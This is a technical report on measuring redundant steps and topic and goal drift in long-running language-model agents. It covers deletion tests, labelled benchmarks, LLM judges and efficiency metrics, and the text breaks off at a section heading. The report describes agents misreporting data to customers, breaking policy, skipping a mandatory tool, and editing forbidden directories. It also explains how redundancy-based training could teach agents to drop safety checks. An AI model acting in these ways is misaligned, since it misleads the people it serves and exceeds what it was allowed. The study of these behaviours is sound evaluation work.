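# Redundant Steps and Topic Drift in Long-Running Language-Model Agents: Measurement and Reliability

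## What an agent run is, and what redundancy and drift mean

A language-model agent is a system in which a large language model works on a task by taking actions, such as querying a database, running a program or editing a file. It reads the result of each action and uses it to choose the next one. Companies use agents for programming, customer service and research, and a single task can take hundreds of actions. Long runs are prone to redundancy, where the agent takes steps the task did not need, such as fetching the same record twice, and to drift, where it moves away from what the user asked for. A run can contain both and still end in a correct answer, so evaluators have begun to examine the whole run as well as its result.

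### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how Codex CLI, a programming agent from OpenAI, works. The software first sends the model a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message. The model either writes a message to the user or requests a tool call by naming a tool and supplying its arguments. If it requests a call, the software executes it, appends the call and its result to the prompt, and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model writes to the user.

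Codex does not rely on state stored on the server, so even at the fortieth call the model works only from the text of the prompt. That text grows as the session continues, and a useless result stays in every later prompt alongside the instructions. By Bolin's account, the total amount of data sent rises with the square of the session's length, although caching avoids most of the repeated computation. The prompt must also fit within the context window, the maximum number of tokens (word fragments) the model can handle in one query. When a session passes a set threshold, Codex performs compaction, which replaces the earlier material with a shorter substitute so that work can continue.

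The harness, or scaffold, is the software around the model that supplies the tools, runs the calls, sets the limits and keeps the records. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. If an agent fetches a record twice, the model may be at fault for overlooking the first result, or the harness for cutting it out of the prompt.

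A trajectory is the full record of a run, including its messages, reasoning, tool calls and results. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) write it as a sequence $T = (s_1, s_2, \dots, s_n)$ in *Beyond the Final Answer*. Each step before the last, $s_t = (th_t, a_t, i_t, o_t)$, consists of the model's thought, the tool it chose, the input it gave the tool, and the observation that came back. The last step contains the final answer.

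### What the final result leaves out

Most tests of agents grade the outcome, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes from what the agent reports. For example, when an agent writes that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Three outcome-based tests recur in research on redundancy and drift.

- τ²-bench, which Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, introduced, puts an agent in conversation with a simulated customer of a shop, an airline or a telecom company, under a written company policy, and scores it mainly on the final state of the records.
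- GAIA, by Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, consists of 466 questions that call for web browsing and other tools, each with one short answer that the agent must match almost exactly.
- SWE-bench Verified asks for fixes to 500 reviewed issues in public Python projects and runs the projects' tests on the result; OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it, citing flawed tests and models that had seen the solutions in training.

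In τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, a known sequence of tool calls produces a target state, and a run passes if it ends in an equivalent one. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) notes that this single yes-or-no check doesn't measure efficiency or the quality of the conversation. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, point out that a success after twenty turns counts the same as a success after three. They reexamined τ-bench runs by three models and found that between 27% and 78% of the reported successes contained a violation, such as breaking company policy or misreporting data to the customer. A language model judged the violations, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes τ²-bench agents that skipped a mandatory calculator tool and did the arithmetic without it. If the total was right, the run could still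 pass.

Total run time and benchmark scores are poor substitutes for examining an agent's steps. In the same τ-bench experiments, GPT-5 took around two minutes or more per task and Mistral-Large-3 took under thirty seconds, yet GPT-5 scored better at avoiding redundant and irrelevant calls. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026) describes teams working on coding agents who see a benchmark score shift by a few points and cannot tell why. Longer tasks make this worse, because the mistake in a failed run could be in any of three hundred calls instead of any of five, while the grade is still only pass or fail.

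Anthropic makes a reasonable case that it is often better to grade what an agent produced than the path it took. It found that tests requiring particular tool calls in a particular order were too rigid, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers had not thought of. Its example is a τ²-bench flight-booking problem in which the model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy, got the customer a better deal, and failed the test. But τ²-bench had prescribed an end state and no route, so the example counts against fixed answer keys in general. The objection is also much weaker against an evaluator who asks whether a run would have succeeded without a given step, because that question does not assume a correct route.

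A program can count turns and tokens, but it cannot easily decide whether a lookup was irrelevant, which takes judgement. Evaluators often give this task to an LLM judge, a language model that reads the trajectory along with a set of criteria and returns labels or scores. Cao and colleagues took the counts from the logs and had GPT-5 look for redundant calls, irrelevant tools and queries made after the task was complete. LLM judges are flexible and cost less than human experts, but their verdicts on the same trajectory can vary. Anthropic recommends calibrating them against experts and letting them answer "Unknown". Studies cited by Kim and colleagues also find that LLM judges tend to perform worse as the text gets longer and more complex, which is a problem because long runs most need checking.

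### Ten calls to cancel a booking

In an invented run, a customer with two airline bookings, A and B, asks the airline's agent to cancel and refund A. The agent makes ten calls.

| Call | Action | Result | In the reference solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up the user | Profile listing bookings A and B | Yes |
| 2 | Look up booking A | Details of A | Yes |
| 3 | Look up booking B | Details of B | No |
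| 4 | Look up booking A | Same details as in call 2 | No |
| 5 | Read the cancellation policy | Policy text | Yes |
| 6 | Cancel booking A | Network error | No |
| 7 | Cancel booking A | Success | Yes |
| 8 | Search for new flights | List of flights | No |
| 9 | Search for new flights in a cheaper fare class | Another list | No |
| 10 | Refund booking A | Success | Yes |

The customer gets what they asked for, so the run passes an outcome check, and so would a run with only calls 1, 2, 5, 7 and 10. Those five calls are the reference solution, a known sequence of steps that completes the task. It may not be the shortest sequence or the only one. If the customer had given a booking number at the start, an agent could perhaps have skipped call 1. The database would also end up the same without call 5, but an agent that never reads the policy is guessing that the airline allows the refund.

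A redundant step is one the agent could have skipped and still completed the task. By this broad definition, calls 3, 4, 6, 8 and 9 are all redundant, though they otherwise have little in common. Call 4 is a duplicate call because it has the same tool, arguments and result as an earlier call. Call 6 did nothing useful because the network failed, which the agent could not have foreseen. Call 7 has the same tool and arguments as call 6 but a different result. It is a necessary retry, because without it the booking would still stand. Call 9 is not a duplicate of call 8, because the fare class changed.

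People disagree about whether call 3 is redundant. The agent may have been checking that it had the right booking, which would make the call an exploratory step, one that looked for something useful but, in hindsight, contributed nothing to the result. *ToolTurns* (2026) defines an efficient call as one that adds new information and belongs to a minimal solution path. Call 3 meets only the first condition, and call 4 meets neither. A stricter evaluator can follow *Redundant or Necessary?* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), whose labelled collection of runs, RedundancyBench, counts both exploratory steps and failed calls as redundant.

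The run contains no loop, which is a series of duplicate calls or repeated action sequences that makes no progress. It would contain one if the agent had fetched booking A six times in a row and never cancelled it.

### Repetition and drift are separate faults

Topic drift occurs when the subject matter of an agent's messages or actions moves away from the task. Call 4 is redundant but on topic, since it concerns the booking the customer wants to cancel. Calls 8 and 9 are also redundant, but they are off topic because nobody asked for a new flight.

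Now suppose the agent makes calls 1, 2, 5 and 7, books a replacement flight, and stops. It has made five calls, as many as the reference solution, and repeated none of them. Any count of duplicates would give this run a perfect score, even though the customer has no refund and now has a ticket they did not want.

Or suppose the agent looks up the user, reads the policy, and then cancels and refunds booking B, which is the wrong trip. Every action concerns cancellation and refunds, so the agent has stayed on topic. A topic measure would have trouble distinguishing this run from a good one, because the two differ in little more than a booking number. So even when a run has no repetition and stays on topic, someone still has to check what the agent did.

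### Topic drift, goal drift and goal shift

Goal drift concerns the objective that an agent's actions serve. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, define it as an agent's tendency to deviate over time from the goal in its original instructions. They infer the goal from the agent's behaviour and make no claims about the model's internals. One of their examples is a coding agent that has permission to modify certain files but gradually extends its edits to forbidden directories, even though the subject matter remains software throughout. Researchers have mainly tested goal drift in simulated stock trading, where *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that recent models hold to their goal well under pressure but often adopt the drift of a weaker agent when they continue from its record.

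An agent can drift from its goal by staying on one topic for too long. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes goal drift as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall goal, commonly when an agent keeps searching a topic after it already has the key information. For example, an airline agent might keep reading cancellation rules after finding the ones it needs, and never cancel the booking. Those extra steps are both redundant and a form of goal drift, even though they are on topic.

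The topic certainly changed at calls 8 and 9, but it is less clear whether the goal did. The agent came back and issued the refund, and it may have searched for flights only because it expected the customer to want another one. Two searches are weak evidence of a new goal. The evidence would be much stronger if the agent had bought the ticket and omitted the refund.

A goal shift is a change of objective that the user makes, and the agent should follow it. If the customer writes after call 7 that they would rather rebook than get a refund, call 8 becomes what the task requires and call 10 becomes the mistake. The ten tool calls are the same as before, so labeling drift requires the user's messages as well as the tool-call log. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on such shifts. One failure it reports is an agent that keeps to its old plan for several turns after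 the customer has changed goals. A test of goal drift would show that agent as staying on task.

The literature does not use these terms consistently. *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (Gooding and Grefenstette, 2025) uses "Goal Drift" for the distance in meaning between a conversation and the user's stated goal, which is topic drift as defined above. In its sample dialogue, the user changes the subject from a television programme to a bottle of tea tree oil after the assistant repeatedly fails to identify the episode. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) uses "intent drift" for what this report calls a goal shift, and *PrivDrift* (2026) uses "topic drift" for unrelated turns that the experimenters insert on purpose. Before comparing two drift scores, it therefore helps to check what changed in each case and whether the agent, the user or the experimenter changed it.

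Drift is not always bad. Gooding and Grefenstette found that people seeking help with troubleshooting were highly sensitive to drift in the conversation, but that measures of directness were only weakly related to satisfaction in creative work and brainstorming.

### Earlier interest in process

Researchers were concerned with how agents reach their answers before 2025, and test design was one of several origins of that concern. Mialon and colleagues observed in 2023 that a wrong chain of reasoning can still lead to the right option in a multiple-choice test. Their benchmark, GAIA, grades only answers, but it uses answers that are hard to guess and questions simple enough that a person can check the reasoning behind an answer.

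Concern about drift comes partly from AI safety research. In 2023, Hendrycks and colleagues described "intrinsification", in which a system adopts a means, such as making money, as a permanent end. Arike and colleagues present their tests partly as a way to study early signs of intrinsification.

Researchers began studying redundancy largely because agents were expensive. Kapoor and colleagues complained in 2024 that popular agents were needlessly complex and costly. That same year, a method called AgentPrune cut token use by 28% to 73% by removing redundant messages between cooperating agents. Benchmarks also began to record something about how an agent worked, as well as whether it succeeded. AgentBoard gave partial credit for progress, and Mobile-Bench counted the calls an agent needed. Hu and colleagues object that measures such as run length, delay and token use are too coarse to show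 how useful any single step was.

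## Deciding which steps of a run were unnecessary

Whether a step was redundant depends on what would have happened without it. Hu and colleagues, who built RedundancyBench, test this by deleting one of the agent's steps from a successful run, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether the run still succeeds. If it does, they count the step as redundant.

In symbols, let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if trajectory $\tau$ completes the task and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\tau^t$ be the same trajectory without step $t$. Then

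$$\Delta_t(\tau) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } Z(\tau) = 1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^t) = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the redundant steps of the run are the set $C(\tau)$ of every $t$ for which $\Delta_t(\tau) = 1$. The user's steps don't count, because a developer cannot optimise the user. An evaluator still has to decide what "succeeds" means and what "everything else unchanged" covers, and the airline run gives very different answers depending on those decisions.

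### The deletion test on ten calls

Suppose success means the right final database state, as it mostly does in τ²-bench, and the later calls stay exactly as recorded. Calls 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 and 9 only read information, and call 6 changed nothing because the network failed, so deleting any of them leaves the final state the same. Eight of the ten calls are then redundant, and only the successful cancellation and the refund are necessary. This is absurd for call 1, which the agent used to find out what bookings the customer had. Deleting it leaves the final state unchanged only because the recorded call 7 already contains the booking number that the agent had looked up.

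Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *TrajEvolve* when they automated the deletion test to produce training labels. Their agents worked in ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. For each step, a program removes the step, replays the other recorded actions and checks whether the task still succeeds. They concluded that replay cannot settle whether an information-gathering step was necessary, so they label all such steps necessary by default. This convention matters little in their two environments, where most actions change something. In the airline run, however, seven of the ten calls only gather information. Under the convention, call 6 would be the only redundant one, but without it the same replay finds eight redundant calls.

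A more useful test is whether the later steps would still have had the information they relied on. Call 1 is now necessary, and so is call 5, because the agent relied on the policy to decide that it could refund the booking. Calls 3, 6, 8 and 9 are still redundant. Calls 2 and 4 returned the same details, so the agent could have skipped either but not both. Testing one call at a time marks both as redundant, so $C(\tau)$ has six members, although the agent could have left out only five calls.

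Wen and colleagues avoid such overcounting by deleting cumulatively. Their program tests the steps from first to last, and leaves out any step it has found redundant while it tests the later ones. If an evaluator applied this to the information in the airline run, call 2 would be deleted, and call 4 would then be necessary as the only remaining source of booking A's details. The count would be right, but the original lookup would be marked redundant instead of the repeat. Working backwards would fix that but cause errors in other runs. In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, an agent opens a cabinet, walks to the bathroom, walks back and takes the clothes. Removing only the walk back makes the run fail, because the agent is then in the wrong room. The program finds the detour redundant only if it deletes the walk to the bathroom first.

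Replay also assumes that the agent would have behaved the same way without the deleted step. Without the policy text, the agent might have refused the refund or read the policy a moment later. *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026), which uses replay to estimate the effect of removing a component from an agent, states the assumption that the removal does not alter later actions or observations. Rerunning the agent from the point of deletion would avoid this assumption. But a model makes different choices from one run to the next, so an evaluator would need many reruns per step to separate the effect of the deletion from chance.

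For tasks that end in an answer, there is a way to let the model react that takes less compute. *JET* (2026), a training method for agents that answer questions about code repositories, makes the agent answer several times after every step and picks the earliest step at which the answers score best. It counts any later steps as over-exploration. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) similarly measures how much can be cut from the end of a model's written reasoning with the model still answering correctly. Both methods find surplus only at the end of a run. The airline run ends with a necessary refund, so they would miss the wasted calls in the middle.

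### Exploration, safety checks and failed runs

Call 3 looks wasteful partly because the reader knows how the run ended. Suppose the customer had asked to cancel "the trip to Lisbon" and the profile listed only booking numbers. The agent would have had to open bookings until it found Lisbon. If it searches $n$ equally likely bookings in random order, it makes $(n-1)/2$ unhelpful lookups on average, or two for a customer with five bookings. No agent could do better with the same information, yet in hindsight all of these lookups are redundant. Counting them as redundant is acceptable when comparing two agents on the same tasks, since both face the same odds, but it makes zero redundancy a poor target. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) instead uses evidence graphs, built by people, in which calls that prepare for useful ones also receive credit.

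Safety checks are a more serious problem. The simulated support desk in *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), like a real payments system, will refund an order even if the agent never checked whether the customer was eligible. When the customer is due the full price, a run without the check ends with the same refund and the same reply as a run with it, so the end-state version of the deletion test marks the check as redundant. But some customers are not eligible, and nobody knows which ones beforehand. An agent trained to drop every step that this version marks as redundant would learn to skip its checks.

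τ²-bench has a similar gap. Its outcome score, as *Willful Disobedience* points out, does not assess required confirmations or verification after an action. The obvious repair is a stricter $Z$. Cao and colleagues disqualify any success that the agent reached by breaking policy, and if $Z$ includes that condition, deleting a mandatory check turns the run into a failure and the check becomes necessary. This only works where someone has written the requirement down. If an agent rereads a booking after cancelling it, just to be sure, the evaluator still has to decide whether that was prudent or wasteful.

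The test cannot identify redundant steps in failed runs. Since $Z(\tau) = 0$, the formula gives $\Delta_t(\tau) = 0$ for every step, so an agent that fetched one record sixty times and gave up would have no redundant steps. Hu and colleagues collected 278 runs and kept only the 200 successes, on the grounds that failed runs often lack a coherent chain of reasoning. In *CodeTracer*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) used annotators for both kinds of run. In successful coding runs, the annotators marked steps that contributed nothing to the solution or that the agent later reverted. In failed runs, they worked back from the failing test to the earliest decision that had led to it. They agreed fairly well on that decision, with a Cohen's κ of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

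Researchers can count waste in failed runs only by changing the definition of waste. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) included failed runs and used a model to decide which calls were removable. The model judged 68.0% of all calls removable. Such a rate is not comparable with one from successful runs only.

### How Hu and colleagues labelled 200 runs

The runs in RedundancyBench come from one model, Qwen-3.6-Plus, working on τ²-bench's retail, telecom and airline tasks. They contain more than 8,000 steps. Hu and colleagues sort redundant steps into four types:

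- An abnormal step is a tool call that fails by accident, for example because of a network error. Call 6 is one.
- A duplicated step is a duplicate call, such as call 4. Because only the later call gets the label, call 2 stays necessary.
- An incorrect step uses a tool that is irrelevant to the task, or makes a call that cannot work yet, such as requesting a user's record before getting the user ID. Calls 8 and 9 fit best here, though someone who thinks the agent was preparing for a rebooking could call them exploratory.
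- An exploratory step is a search that turned out not to help. Call 3 is a textbook case: in Hu and colleagues' own example, an agent has to cancel flight FA-1003 and looks up FA-1002 as well.

The types of unnecessary steps differ in which part of the system is at fault. Call 6 would not justify retraining the model, so an evaluator who is judging the agent rather than the whole system should report abnormal steps separately.

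| Call | Replay, end state only | Replay, reads always kept | Information still available | RedundancyBench label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up the user | Redundant | Necessary | Necessary | Necessary |
| 2. Look up A | Redundant | Necessary | Redundant if call 4 stays | Necessary |
| 3. Look up B | Redundant | Necessary | Redundant | Exploratory |
| 4. Look up A again | Redundant | Necessary | Redundant if call 2 stays | Duplicated |
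| 5. Read the policy | Redundant | Necessary | Necessary | Necessary |
| 6. Cancel A (network error) | Redundant | Redundant | Redundant | Abnormal |
| 7. Cancel A | Necessary | Necessary | Necessary | Necessary |
| 8. Search flights | Redundant | Necessary | Redundant | Incorrect |
| 9. Search cheaper flights | Redundant | Necessary | Redundant | Incorrect |
| 10. Refund A | Necessary | Necessary | Necessary | Necessary |
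| **Redundant calls** | **8** | **1** | **6 singly, 5 together** | **5** |

Hu and colleagues labeled steps without running the deletion test. They began with a program that flagged a step if it repeated an earlier call and got the same result, if its call was not in the reference solution, or if its message contained an error phrase such as "Network timeout". On the airline run, these rules would flag only calls 3, 4, 6, 8 and 9.

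In the second round, six experts in AI agents divided up the runs and corrected the program's output. For each correction, they noted the step, the reason the rule had failed, the new label and their confidence in it. They discussed uncertain cases together. In the third round, each expert reviewed some of another's work. When two experts disagreed strongly, the group revised the guidelines, and the expert whose work was being reviewed relabelled the runs.

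The experts took about an hour to review each run. Some runs have more than 60 steps, and whether a lookup was useful can depend on several things that happened much earlier. But the experts were correcting labels that a program had partly derived from the reference solution, and people who start from a suggested answer tend to stay near it, so the final labels probably lean towards the reference.

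Hu and colleagues also inserted synthetic redundant steps into the runs, because τ²-bench's fixed set of tools limits how an agent can waste steps. The share of redundant steps in the benchmark therefore doesn't show how often Qwen-3.6-Plus wastes steps on its own. It is also unclear whether a judge that finds inserted steps would find natural ones equally well. Mohammadi, who also worked with inserted faults, warns that the mix of inserted faults is unlike the mix of mistakes an agent makes on its own.

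### How well language models find redundant steps

Human labelling takes an hour per run, which is too slow for routine use, so Hu and colleagues tested three LLM judges. Each judge worked in three settings: it received the task and a single step, the step with up to three neighbours on each side, or the whole run, where it labelled all the steps at once. The prompt instructed the judges to mark suspicious calls as redundant.

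Run-level accuracy is the share of runs for which the judge correctly decides whether any step was redundant. Step-level F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged steps that are redundant) and recall (the share of redundant steps that the judge flags), computed for each run and then averaged. The table gives step-level F1 followed by run-level accuracy, both in percent, as unweighted means over the three domains.

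| Judge | One step | Window | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4 / 43.2 | 24.3 / 70.9 | 28.8 / 71.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.2 / 45.1 | 24.9 / 68.5 | 22.9 / 62.2 |
| GPT-4o | 11.5 / 52.9 | 20.5 / 64.8 | 13.4 / 47.3 |

The best published averages are a step-level F1 of 24.88%, for DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a window, and a run-level accuracy of 70.88%, for GPT-5.4 with a window. However, several of the published averages for GPT-5.4 do not match its domain scores. For example, its published F1 when given the whole run is 16.69%, but the mean of its three domain scores is 28.79%, which would be the highest average F1 of any judge.

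Hu and colleagues report that judges do best with a moderate amount of context and get worse with more. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-4o fit that pattern, but GPT-5.4 improved when it saw the whole run, so the decline may depend more on the model than on the length of the context. GPT-5.4 ran without extended thinking, so higher scores are probably possible.

The run-level figures are much higher than the step-level ones, but they are weak evidence that a judge can identify redundant steps. A run counts as flagged if the judge flags any of its steps, and the average run here has about 40. If a judge wrongly flags a tenth of the necessary steps, independently of one another, the chance that it flags nothing in a 40-step run without redundancy is $0.9^{40}$, or about 1.5%. Such a judge would flag nearly every run, so its accuracy would be about the share of runs that contain redundancy. The retail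 results seem to fit this pattern. GPT-5.4 scored 43.18% in both of the wider settings, and GPT-4o scored the same with a window.

Supplying the reference solution helped. Hu and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o on the airline runs:

| Setting | F1 without reference | F1 with reference | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 9.72 | 22.92 | 57.50 | 70.00 |
| Window | 18.67 | 20.92 | 70.00 | 72.50 |
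| Whole run | 12.54 | 24.37 | 52.55 | 67.50 |

(The paper's text attributes the one-step gains to the whole-run setting, but the figures here follow its table.) The judge was given the reference solution, which was also used in the first round of labelling, so it had some of the information behind the labels. Given that, it is surprising that F1 stayed below 25%. Most production tasks have no reference solution to give a judge.

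Judges have done much better on easier versions of the problem. Wen and colleagues trained a small model on their replay labels, and it classified 95.1% of steps correctly in successful household runs and 87.6% in successful shopping runs. Accuracy is more forgiving than F1 when one class is much more common, and their rule that every read is necessary is easy to learn. In one kind of fault inserted into Mohammadi's support-desk runs, the agent repeated an order lookup instead of reading the policy. A 14-billion-parameter model instructed to check each step caught all 50 of these faults and flagged none of 100 clean runs, but those runs followed a short fixed script. The conversations in RedundancyBench are several times as long, and the judge often has to know how they ended.

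Mohammadi's results also show that recall means little by itself. An 8-billion-parameter judge caught 99% of inserted faults but also flagged every clean run. Mohammadi recommends comparing each altered run with the clean run it came from and taking the difference between the two flag rates. For this judge, the difference is about zero. The same comparison would suit RedundancyBench's inserted steps.

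### Correcting a redundancy rate for the judge's mistakes

A judge that is unreliable about single steps can still give a usable estimate of the overall rate, provided the evaluator knows how often it errs. Two numbers are needed. Sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of redundant steps that the judge flags, and specificity, $q_0$, is the share of necessary steps that it correctly leaves alone. If the true share of redundant steps is $\theta$, then the share that the judge flags is

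$$p = q_1\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta).$$

The first term is the correct flags and the second is the false alarms. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for $\theta$ and arrives at a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

Suppose a judge with sensitivity 0.6 and specificity 0.9 labels 1,000 steps, of which 100 are redundant. It flags 60 of the redundant steps and 90 of the 900 necessary ones, 150 in all. Without correcting for the judge's errors, an evaluator would report 15% redundancy. The correction gives (0.15 − 0.10) / 0.5 = 0.10, the true rate. But it doesn't identify the redundant steps, since 90 of the 150 flags are still wrong. Pooled over all the steps, this judge has an F1 of 48%, far above any judge's average across the three domains of RedundancyBench.

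In practice nobody knows $q_0$ and $q_1$, so *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates them from a calibration set, a sample that people have labelled. An F1 score can't replace these estimates because specificity can't be calculated from it.

The calibration set has to be fairly large. Suppose an evaluator spends ten hours labelling ten runs of 40 steps and finds 40 redundant steps and 360 necessary ones. Even if the judge's errors are independent, calibration alone gives the corrected rate in the example a standard error of about three percentage points, so the estimate of 10% has a 95% interval from roughly 4% to 16%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, because necessary steps are much more common.

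Weak judges make this worse. The denominator, $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, is zero for a judge that flags redundant and necessary steps equally often. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction becomes unstable as the denominator gets small. With a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.6, the denominator is 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged share moves the estimate by ten points.

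When a judge flags nothing, no correction can recover the true rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026), on judges of customer-transaction agents in production, reports a case where the flagged share was zero and concludes that only independent human labels could have bounded the true rate. It also warns against mixing units, such as using a sensitivity measured over whole runs to correct a rate measured over steps.

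The judge's error rates must also hold for the runs whose rate the evaluator wants to correct. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that the correction goes wrong when a judge's errors vary between items and the calibration sample doesn't reflect that variation. In RedundancyBench, GPT-5.4 given the whole run had an F1 of 57% on telecom runs and 8% on retail runs, so error rates measured on telecom runs would be a poor basis for correcting a retail rate. Using error rates from Qwen's runs to correct another model's rate would similarly assume that the judge makes the same errors on both models' runs.

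## Counting repeated calls and comparing run length with a reference

People need about an hour to label one run, and LLM judges often pick the wrong steps. Evaluators can avoid both problems by using a short program to compute scores from the log, such as how many calls the agent made and how many repeat an earlier call. These scores involve no judgement about whether a call was useful, which makes them quick to compute and repeatable but also easy to misread.

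### Run length against a reference solution

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoAgentBench*, test agents on 53 map-analysis tasks, each with a reference solution that experts reviewed. For every task the agent completes, they compute

$$\text{Eff} = \frac{N_{\text{ref}}}{\max(N_{\text{ref}}, N_{\text{run}})}$$

where $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the number of steps in the reference solution and $N_{\text{run}}$ is the number the agent took. The airline run has five reference calls and ten actual ones, so it scores 5/10, or 50%. The maximum in the denominator stops the score from going above 100% when the agent finds a shorter route than the reference.

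The ratio shows how much longer a run was than the reference, but not which calls were wasted. It can also improve when an agent behaves worse. If the airline agent had skipped the policy check, its score would have risen to 5/9, or 56%. Valid routes that are longer than the reference also score lower. *ProcCtrlBench* (2026), which evaluates how coding agents work, warns that long runs are not necessarily flawed, especially when an agent is debugging a whole repository or validating its work in stages.

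Yu and colleagues' results show that the ratio is a poor measure of quality. In one set-up, the agent wrote a complete plan and then carried it out without adjusting to errors. All seven models had an average efficiency of at least 99%, but a judge model that compared their maps with the reference maps gave none of them more than 3.9 points out of 100. The efficiency average covers only completed tasks, so tasks that an agent failed to complete do not lower it.

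When agents could instead read each result before choosing the next step, the Claude model's efficiency was 82.4%, compared with 87.1% for a basic agent without explicit reasoning. Its map score was 78.1, compared with 66.6. The retries seem to have been worthwhile in this case. But the map scores of three of the seven models fell with the same change, so extra steps do not reliably improve the result.

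Efficiency scores also depend on the averaging method. Yu and colleagues report a macro average, which is the mean of the task scores, and a micro average, which adds up the steps of all tasks before dividing and so gives long runs more weight. With one set-up, Llama-3.1-8B had a macro efficiency of 68.2% and a micro efficiency of 42.4%, which suggests that many of its excess steps came from a few very long runs.

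Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RS-Claw*, also report an "efficiency", but they divide the agent's calls by the reference calls, so a higher number is worse. (Five people worked on both this paper and Yu and colleagues'.) The airline run scores 10/5, or 2.0. This version doesn't cap the credit for short runs, so a run that gives up halfway scores 0.5 and, in an average, can cancel out one that makes 1.5 times the reference number of calls. Inverting one paper's average doesn't give the other's. For example, two runs that take one and three times the reference length average 2.0, which inverts to 50%, but Yu and colleagues' formula gives them a macro average of 67%.

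Liu and colleagues built an agent for satellite-image analysis that looks up tool descriptions as it needs them. With GPT-5 planning its own steps, this agent made 3.38 calls per reference call, while a version with all the tool descriptions in its prompt made 2.43. The look-up agent was still more accurate, answering 68.7% of questions correctly against 65.7%, and it used fewer input tokens, about 107,000 per question against 134,000. With the smaller model Qwen3-32b, the look-up agent had both the highest accuracy and the best ratio of calls to reference calls.

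An evaluator with a reference solution can also compare the order of the tools. Yu and colleagues measure what share of the reference sequence appears in the run in the right order, ignoring anything in between. The airline run contains all five reference tools in order, so it scores 100% despite its wasted calls. They also have a stricter measure that stops counting at the first difference. Calls 1 and 2 match the reference but call 3 does not, so the run scores 2/5, or 40%. *TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses an exact-match test that requires the same tools as the reference. The airline run fails this test because it includes a flight search, which the reference does not.

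### Repeated calls

Counting duplicates needs no reference solution. Call 4 is the only duplicate in the airline run, so the exact-duplicate share is 1/10, or 10%. A simpler program that compared only tools and arguments, not results, would also flag call 7, the necessary retry, and the share would double to 20%.

Comparing results prevents this mistake whenever something has changed between the two calls, as when an agent rereads a file it has just edited. It does not help with polling. An agent that keeps checking whether a payment has cleared may get the answer "pending" five times, and an exact-duplicate rule flags four of those checks even if the agent had no better action available. Exact matching can also miss real repeats, because two lookups of the same booking never match if every result carries a timestamp.

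A similarity threshold deals with the timestamps. Jaccard similarity is the number of items two sets share, divided by the number of different items in both together:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Ye and colleagues count a call as a near-duplicate if it uses the same tool as an earlier call, its arguments are at least 0.8 similar, and its result is at least 0.9 similar to some earlier result. This rule flagged 1,307 of 7,964 calls, and their LLM judge labeled 99.8% of the flagged calls removable. The judge labeled 61.0% of all the base model's calls removable, so some of this agreement would be expected by chance, but 99.8% is far above that rate. If the same 61.0% applies to the 7,964 calls, the rule found only about 27% of the removable ones.

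*LAMMI-Pathology* (Su and Wang, 2026), which describes an agent that answers questions about tissue images, counts pairs of calls instead. A pair is redundant if both calls use the same tool and their inputs have a similarity above 0.7. The score is the number of redundant pairs divided by the number of possible pairs. The airline run's ten calls form 45 pairs, of which two are redundant (calls 2 and 4, and calls 6 and 7), so its score is 2/45, or 4.4%.

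That figure depends on how the program splits the inputs into items, which Su and Wang do not specify. If the flight searches in calls 8 and 9 each list an origin, a destination, a date and a fare class, and the program treats each value as one item, the calls have five distinct items between them and share three. Their similarity is 0.6, so they do not match. If both searches also listed the same number of passengers and the same currency, the similarity would be 5/7, or 0.71. The pair would then count as a match and the score would rise to 6.7%, even though the agent had done nothing different.

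The number of pairs also grows roughly with the square of the run's length. If the airline agent served a second customer in exactly the same way, the log would have 20 calls and four matching pairs out of 190. The score would drop from 4.4% to 2.1%, even though the share of wasted calls would be the same. Loops raise the score, because six identical calls in a ten-call run produce 15 matching pairs out of 45, or 33%.

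A low score may also come from an agent that rarely uses its tools correctly. In one of Su and Wang's tests, an agent running InternVL3.5-8B had a redundancy rate of 0.8%, but its F1 score for overlap with the expected tools was only 0.031 out of 1.

### Three identical calls in a row

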